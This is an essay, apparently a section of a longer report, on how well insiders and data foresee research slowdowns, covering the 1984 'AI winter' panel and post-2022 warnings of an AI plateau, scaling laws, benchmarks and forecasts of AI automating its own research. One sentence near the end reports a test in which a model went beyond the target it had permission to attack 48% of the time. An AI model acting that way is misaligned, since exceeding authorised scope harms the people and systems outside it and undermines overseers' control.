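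Attention can also stay high during a stall. Physicists still publish and cite unconfirmed theories beyond the Standard Model, so a forecast based on citations would miss that plateau.

Kang and colleagues have some evidence that success was not the main reason their subfields collapsed. The collapsed subfields had produced less of the kind of work that clinical studies tend to cite, and we would expect more of it if most had led to cures. But many biological questions have answers that never reach a clinic, and a laboratory method can become obsolete without having been wrong. To settle the matter, someone would have to read the literature of a random sample of the 4,480 and record why researchers left.

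For heart stem cells, failed replications were an earlier and more specific warning than falling citations. In 2004 Charles Murry and colleagues reported in *Nature* that stem cells from bone marrow did not turn into heart muscle after a heart attack. Anversa's 2002 paper was still gaining citations quickly then, and had nearly 500 by 2007. A forecaster who read the replication attempts could have doubted the field's central claim at least three years before the fall in citations made the problem obvious.

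## Warnings from inside a field: the AI boom of the 1980s

Researchers often notice trouble in their field before it shows up in publications or budgets, so their unease could be a useful early signal. The best-documented case is a 1984 panel discussion in Austin, Texas, at the annual meeting of the main American AI association. Money was pouring into AI, and the boom began to collapse about three years later. Most of the speakers expected support for the field to hold up, although people now remember the panel as having predicted the collapse. The collapse mainly affected funding and commercial interest, while research kept advancing in areas the panel hardly discussed.

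### Expert systems

The boom centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from a human specialist. An invented rule for assembling computers might be "if the order includes a disk drive and no controller is free, add a controller". A separate part of the program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to a case and links them. Because the engine does not depend on the subject, companies could sell it without rules, as a "shell", for customers to add their own. To write the rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, ran the program on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it.

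Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had built such programs for chemistry and for diagnosing blood infections. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, XCON was the example that persuaded businesses. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to work out how to configure each customer's computer. XCON started with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts total investment in 1985 at around $1 billion. Several companies also sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the language used in most AI research.

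Governments also invested in AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could converse and reason, and Feigenbaum warned Americans that they would fall behind. In 1983 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme. Its planned applications were a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

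### What the panel said

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale. He said that researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years felt a "deep unease" about inflated expectations. He then described a worst case in which, five years later, Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation had failed, every start-up had gone under, large companies had lost interest, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

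Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the gloomiest speaker. A former student, Robert Wilensky, had told him that doomsday had already arrived because there was "no content in this conference". A DARPA official had complained of having more research money than researchers. Schank recalled that ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had accused him of promising too much, and he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he had not, and that fifty might not be enough. He said he kept finding more reasons why the problems were hard, while fewer people worked on them because joining a start-up was easier.

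Schank also predicted how the funding would run out. Large companies were starting AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied AI. These groups would produce less than their companies expected, and the companies' presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, who could overrule DARPA.

The other speakers were calmer:

- *Ron Ohlander*, who ran DARPA's AI programmes, expected a "shakeout" among the companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow.
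- *B. Chandrasekaran* of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. He compared AI to biotechnology, where companies had survived a period of incredible claims.
- *John McDermott*, XCON's designer, doubted that disappointment would cost the field its funding. He thought people whose expectations proved wrong would simply become better informed.

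None of the panel's speakers described the chain reaction that Schank and Marvin Minsky are often said to have predicted, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders then make deep cuts, and serious research ends. Minsky was not on the panel, and Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". Drew McDermott's worst case began with failed projects, and he mentioned it mainly to explain why the field should discipline itself.

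### How the worst case turned out

| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic Computing collapses and its vehicles fail | DARPA dropped its main vehicle project at the end of 1987, and the programme faded away by 1993 |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project missed its main goals but ran until 1992 |
| Every start-up fails | The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, but several leading expert-system firms lasted until the late 1990s or longer |
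| Large companies lose interest | Many did, over several years |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Federal funding was still rising in 1988, and grants became harder to get later |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, mostly in the 1990s |

Communications of the ACM goes too far, particularly on research funding, in saying that the worst case had arrived "just as described" by the end of the decade. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Funding for DARPA's Strategic Computing programme fell from $132 million in 1988 to less than $100 million in 1990, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). Even so, the defence website War on the Rocks puts the programme's total spending at over $1 billion, roughly what DARPA had planned. Ohlander's forecast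 was therefore right for about four years.

The lead time depends on which event we count. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, two years after the panel, and the Lisp machine market and the vehicle project failed a year later. Strategic Computing's budget fell below $100 million about six years after the panel, and *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, dates the low point to around 1999. Schank said a doctorate in his laboratory took five or six years at the time of the panel. A student who started one in 1984 would have finished in 1989 or 1990, just as the jobs were disappearing, so a warning in 1984 would have been early enough to be useful.

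### Was Schank right about the cause?

The first part of Schank's prediction was largely correct. Many companies could not develop the skills to use expert systems well, and those that tried to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain the programs. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. The firms that sold shells also struggled, because most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge to put in them.

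The Lisp machines failed for a different reason. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems became powerful enough to do the same work for much less money, which would have ruined the Lisp machine manufacturers even if their customers had been happy with AI.

At DARPA, the pressure came mostly from above. Roland and Shiman describe general budget cuts, including those under a deficit-reduction law, and a Congress that wanted products instead of promises. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the office responsible for computing research and moved money from AI and its applications to parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. None of these pressures came from disappointed company presidents. Schank's essay *The Current State Of AI*, from the year before the panel, had come closer to what happened. It pointed out that sympathetic officials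 had to defend AI to Congress or to "some applications-oriented Admiral", and said it was only a matter of time before somebody told the field to "put up or shut up".

Ohlander had told the audience that there was no chance of DARPA abandoning AI work as it had abandoned speech recognition in the 1970s, citing the enthusiasm of the agency's director, Robert Cooper. A forecast based on a director's enthusiasm is reliable only if the director stays, and Cooper left in July 1985. The agency had three more permanent directors before the end of the decade.

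### What expert systems could not do

Some of the disappointment reflected real limits. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered and did not detect that they had reached it. A program for diagnosing blood infections would still have looked for bacteria in a patient whose only problem was a broken leg. Expert systems also could not learn, so people had to rewrite the rules whenever the subject matter changed.

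Entering the knowledge took enormous work. In the 1980s Doug Lenat started Cyc to write down everyday knowledge by hand, much like the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but his larger vision has not materialised.

DARPA had expected faster computers to help, and planned to go from systems with 2,000 rules, running 50 to 100 of them per second, to systems with 30,000 rules running 12,000 per second. At the panel, Chandrasekaran criticised this belief that "all it takes is more of the same". He argued that the field had weak theories of knowledge and even weaker theories of how to use it. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also found "several serious weaknesses" in expert systems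 that would take "fundamental breakthroughs" to overcome.

The computers did get faster, but Roland and Shiman conclude that AI "did not scale". This fits the definition of a conceptual bottleneck, since neither money nor computing power removed the obstacle. A forecaster in 1985 could have identified it from Chandrasekaran's remarks and the advice to Congress, without relying on anyone's mood.

### What advanced during the winter

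The second AI winter lasted from about 1987 until around 2000, but several lines of research made their most important progress in those years or just before:

- *Speech recognition.* By 1984 IBM had a system that could transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. It used statistics from large amounts of text instead of hand-written rules. By 1997 customers could buy similar software for a home computer.
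- *Uncertain reasoning.* In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which represent how strongly each belief depends on others and update all of them when new evidence arrives. Expert systems had handled uncertainty with arbitrary rules.
- *Neural networks.* Researchers learned to train networks with several layers, as the earlier section on AI's limits described, and Bell Labs used them to read handwritten digits.

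Most of this work took place outside the leading AI laboratories, and some of the researchers did not call it AI. Expert systems also remained in use under other names, such as "business logic". A 1997 estimate put more than 12,000 separate systems in use. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though partly because the rules on patenting algorithms became looser.

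The cuts also damaged work that was going well. In March 1988 Lockheed gave a very successful demonstration of its version of the pilot's assistant. Soon afterwards DARPA, under pressure to deliver products, ordered the project to drop its riskier research and build something ready for an existing aircraft. The engineers chose more conservative technology, and an Air Force scientist on the project considered the final 1992 version a failure. That result would have misled a forecaster who used it to judge the original ideas.

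The panel was right to worry about money and expert systems, but its unease was a false alarm if we read it as a forecast that AI research would stall.

### Signs a forecaster could have counted

Several of the panel's complaints point to things that someone could have measured at the time.

| Complaint | What to count | What the record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More money than researchers | Budget per trained researcher | Strategic Computing tripled the yearly budget of DARPA's AI programme, from $14 million to $44 million |
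| Company groups without training | Share of staff with research experience | No good figures |
| Flight from hard problems | Basic research as a share of federal AI funding | Fell from 42% in 1984 to 31% in 1988, although the amount nearly doubled |
| Derivative work | Papers that apply a known method to a new subject | The conference's expert-systems category shrank from 19 papers in 1983 to 6 in 1984 |
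| Few working systems | Systems in daily use | When a questioner asked for successes other than XCON, John McDermott named several but did not know how much their owners used them |

The best of these signs was probably that funding grew faster than the supply of researchers. A budget can triple in a year or two, but training a researcher takes much longer, so the extra money has to go to whoever is available. In 1984 DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system that all its military applications could use. It gave the job to two California start-ups, both of which Feigenbaum had helped to found. One had a promising proposal but no track record, and the other had until recently been selling software to geneticists. Roland and Shiman point out that these were the best proposals DARPA received.

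The number of conference papers was misleading. In his 1983 essay, Schank complained that conference committees were rejecting large numbers of papers as "junk", and that students were applying existing methods to one more subject, for example by building an expert system for making paint. Yet expert systems took up a smaller share of the 1984 programme than before. The organisers may have filtered out such papers or put them in other categories, and much of the commercial work was shown on the exhibition floor.

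These signs may also be common in booms that end well. Any field that suddenly attracts money will be short of trained people for a while, and Chandrasekaran could point to biotechnology as a field that had recently survived a boom. To find out how well the signs predict a bad ending, somebody would have to count them in a set of booms chosen without regard to how they ended.

### How well do insiders foresee a slowdown?

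There seems to be no systematic study of how well experts predict slowdowns in their own fields. The panel is a very small sample, and its members' predictions were mixed. Drew McDermott described the danger accurately but thought it unlikely. John McDermott argued that disappointed customers would stay, which was wrong for many companies. Ohlander was right about the shakeout and, for a few years, about the money. Schank was right that a reckoning would come but wrong about much of how it would happen.

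The shared unease was therefore a better guide than most of the forecasts. One reason may be that the speakers had to make their forecasts in public, in front of investors and a funder, while the unease came from private conversations. Scannell's drug specialists, who knew that their disease models were poor but seldom said so, had a similar reason to keep quiet. Financial interest does not explain everyone's position, though. John McDermott, who was among the most optimistic, had founded an AI company, but Schank, who was less optimistic, had one too.

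The panel is famous partly because an AI winter followed, and few people republish warnings that proved wrong. Insiders can also be too optimistic, as fusion scientists were for decades when they predicted dates for fusion power.

Their judgement of rival approaches may be worse still. In 1983 Elaine Rich published what became one of the two main AI textbooks. She dismissed learning programs that start from a random network in two sentences, because none had met "with any degree of success". That was a fair summary of the record, but the paper that popularised backpropagation appeared three years later. Like the panel, she knew the weaknesses of existing work better than what researchers in other departments were about to produce.

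## Forecasts of a plateau in AI since 2022

Since 2022 critics, journalists and some leading researchers have repeatedly warned that AI was close to a plateau. Most of these warnings were about one method, training ever larger neural networks on ever more text. They were partly right about that method but were false alarms about the field as a whole, because researchers found other ways to turn computing power into better results, and by late 2026 progress had sped up. It is much less certain how long this can last, since the supply of chips, power and money cannot keep growing at its recent rate.

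### The main warnings

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies, wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He was referring to systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had built larger models and found that the gains faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus also argued that neural networks do well on cases like those they have seen but do poorly on new ones. His example was a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program that manipulated symbols by explicit rules beat the best neural network by three to one. He thought the field needed hybrids of the two approaches. He did not give a date for a plateau or a way to measure one.

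The next wave came in November 2024, when Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting diminishing returns from their newest models. Bloomberg also reported that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, and that the companies were struggling to find fresh human-written text. According to Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit*, OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and some OpenAI researchers saw no gain in areas such as coding. Others soon used these reports to forecast a slowdown across the whole field. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, on the website of Georgetown University's law school, concluded that "explosive, exponential AI growth may be coming to an end".

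In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told a large AI conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. His reason, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, was that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet".

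Many people had expected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI would not get much better.

### Why larger training runs bring smaller gains

A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next word. A loss of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words (e³ is about 20). In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as the computing power used in training, C, goes up:

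loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

This is a scaling law. If a model starts with a loss of 3, the law gives these figures:

| Computing power | Loss | Equally likely words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 14 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 8 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11%, so successive gains shrink in absolute terms. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. This could already be calculated in 2020, so smaller gains from larger runs were not in themselves a sign that anything had gone wrong. Under the law, the loss does not plateau, at least until it nears the level at which the text itself is unpredictable. The law also does not specify how useful a model with a given loss is. Marcus made a similar point when he wrote that predicting words is not the same as comprehension.

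The supply of text was the more serious limit. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that extra computing power is best split between a larger model and more text, so a run with 100 times the computing power needs about ten times the text. If developers run short of good text, they have to repeat what they have or use worse material, and they gain less than expected from the scaling law.

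### What changed

In September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the simplest version of this training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write the solutions, so the shortage of human text matters much less, but the method does need problems whose answers a program can check.

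Developers also began to use far more computing power when a model answers. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts and a checker can recognise a correct solution, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. Some companies now spend very large sums on this. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most, whose spending on coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day each at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

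AI models then started to do a noticeable share of AI research. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, cites Anthropic's figures, in which its model Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26% in August.

### The record on benchmarks

The ARC-AGI tests are a good check on Marcus's argument, because their designers built them so that memorisation would not help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Every puzzle has a different rule. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first version remained a useful test from 2019 to 2024. Large language models' scores barely improved in those years, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored about 5%. In December 2024, a week after Sutskever's talk, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

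François Chollet and colleagues then introduced a harder version in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). People take about 300 seconds on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Models from outside the largest companies also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the annual competition, where entries must run offline, scored 91.25% on the same test, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

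The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system in an unfamiliar interactive game without telling it the rules or the goal. Leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Scores since then have depended heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% for that model, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the organisers' standard set-up. Even the lower figure is more than 60 percentage points above the leading scores of six months earlier.

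These tests will soon be useless for detecting a stall, because a score cannot pass 100%. Time horizons (the length of software task that a system completes half the time) have no such ceiling. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Two weeks after GPT-5 came out, then, horizons were doubling about 50% faster than their long-run average. Greenblatt had thought they might reach eight hours by then, and GPT-5's was a little over two. People who hoped for a leap had reason to be disappointed, even though the trend was speeding up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time later fell to around 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

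### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

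The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept the same pace. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but none of these numbers looks like a plateau.

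Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if the doubling is real. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year and training runs still do, doubling the total to four units requires better methods to contribute three. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, settles on roughly ten times, because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

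The same reasoning shows how progress could slow. As in the fields where research productivity keeps falling, research labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The number of human researchers grows slowly, so nearly all of that growth has to come from better AI.

### Right about the method, wrong about the field

| Warning | Larger training runs on text | AI as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
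| Marcus, March 2022 | Early, since GPT-4 was a large advance a year later | False alarm |
| Press reports, November 2024 | Mostly right about the models they described | False alarm where writers extended them to the field |
| Sutskever, December 2024 | Right that text would run short, too strong if he meant that pre-training would stop mattering | He forecast a change of method and no stall |
| Reaction to GPT-5, August 2025 | Right that there was no leap | False alarm |

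The reporters had good sources. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its developer service within months, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. But pre-training continued, and OpenAI credits it, along with reinforcement learning, for GPT-6 Astra.

Sutskever's forecast was the most useful of these because he also suggested what might replace the old method. His candidates were agents, synthetic data (text that models generate) and more computation at the time of answering, as in o1. Because o1 was already on sale when the warnings appeared, a forecaster in November 2024 could have seen this alternative too. In matrix multiplication, by contrast, the barriers did not indicate what method would get past them.

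Marcus's forecast is harder to score. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That is a narrower claim than the title suggests, and nobody has tested it because companies changed their methods. He can also claim some credit for the remedy, since today's systems write and run code, which is symbol manipulation, and Faisal attributes some of the recent gains on ARC puzzles to symbolic reasoning. However, the systems that use these tools are still large neural networks, and Marcus had expected deep learning to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI would need.

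His complaint about trust has held up better than his forecast. In an OpenAI test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did so.

### Limits on chips, power, money and data

The strongest reasons to expect slower progress now are external constraints. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that electricity and chip production would probably be the tightest limits on training, but would still allow a run by 2030 about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. That leaves plenty of room for larger training runs for a few years, but the estimate is of little use for forecasting the 2030s.

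The size of the world economy limits how long spending on AI can keep growing. If companies spent $1 trillion a year on computing for AI and tripled the amount every year, they would pass the world's present economic output (roughly $120 trillion) in less than five years. So far, though, revenue growth has sped up each year. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026. Most of the increase comes from Anthropic, and it is unclear whether one company can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the market.

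Even forecasters who expect very fast progress take these limits seriously. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected growth in training runs and research staff to slow.

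On Cotra's simplified numbers, a halt in the growth of training runs would once have halved the rate of progress, from two units to one. At the new, faster pace, a halt would at first cut the rate by a quarter, from four units to three. The real effect would be larger, since experiments need chips too.

Data may become a limit in a new form. Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts work best when a program can check the answer, and most of METR's evidence also comes from tasks of that kind. Nobody can quickly check whether a business strategy or a ten-year research plan is good. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. He thinks AI research is an exception, because a laboratory can test whether a new training method works.

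### The forecasts for 2027 and for 2040

In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved the AI Futures Project's dates sharply forward. All of its authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods:

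| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because every method relies on data from the same company. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that fully replaces software engineers had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group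 now infers from METR. The group deserves credit for publishing the miss, but a model that was so far off within three months may well be wrong again, in either direction.

The technology writer Ramez Naam set out the opposing case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but Naam calculates that this loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest in order to sustain itself. In support, he argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's estimate contradicted this less than six weeks later. His main calculation could still be right, because AI can double the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining loop. Naam still expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology.

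Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a similar doubt. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his middle estimate for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's main reason is that the faster forecast requires AI to keep improving for many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, and he thinks the evidence for this is too thin. Neither Erdil nor Naam is forecasting a stall.

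### What would count for each side

| Measure | Fits the forecasts for 2027 | Fits a slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's pace, compared with 2024–2025 | Well above double, and rising | Falls back towards the old pace |
| Doubling time of time horizons | 3.5 months or less | About seven months |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Over half by mid-2027, nearly all by the end of the year | Levels off well short of that |

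A forecaster would also have to track computing power and spending to tell whether a bottleneck caused a slowdown, since a chip shortage or a government-ordered pause could slow progress too. METR would need longer tasks to keep measuring time horizons.

Erdil has made two easily checked predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects much more, so if these predictions come true, that would not favour Erdil over him, and if they fail, that would count against both forecasters, but more heavily against Kokotajlo.

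Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most directly about whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Suppose someone now thinks they are equally likely to be right, and takes Erdil's probability for this outcome as 20% and Kokotajlo's as 50%. If it happens, the probability that Kokotajlo had the better view rises to 71% (0.5 / 0.7). If it does not, the probability falls to 38% (0.5 / 1.3).
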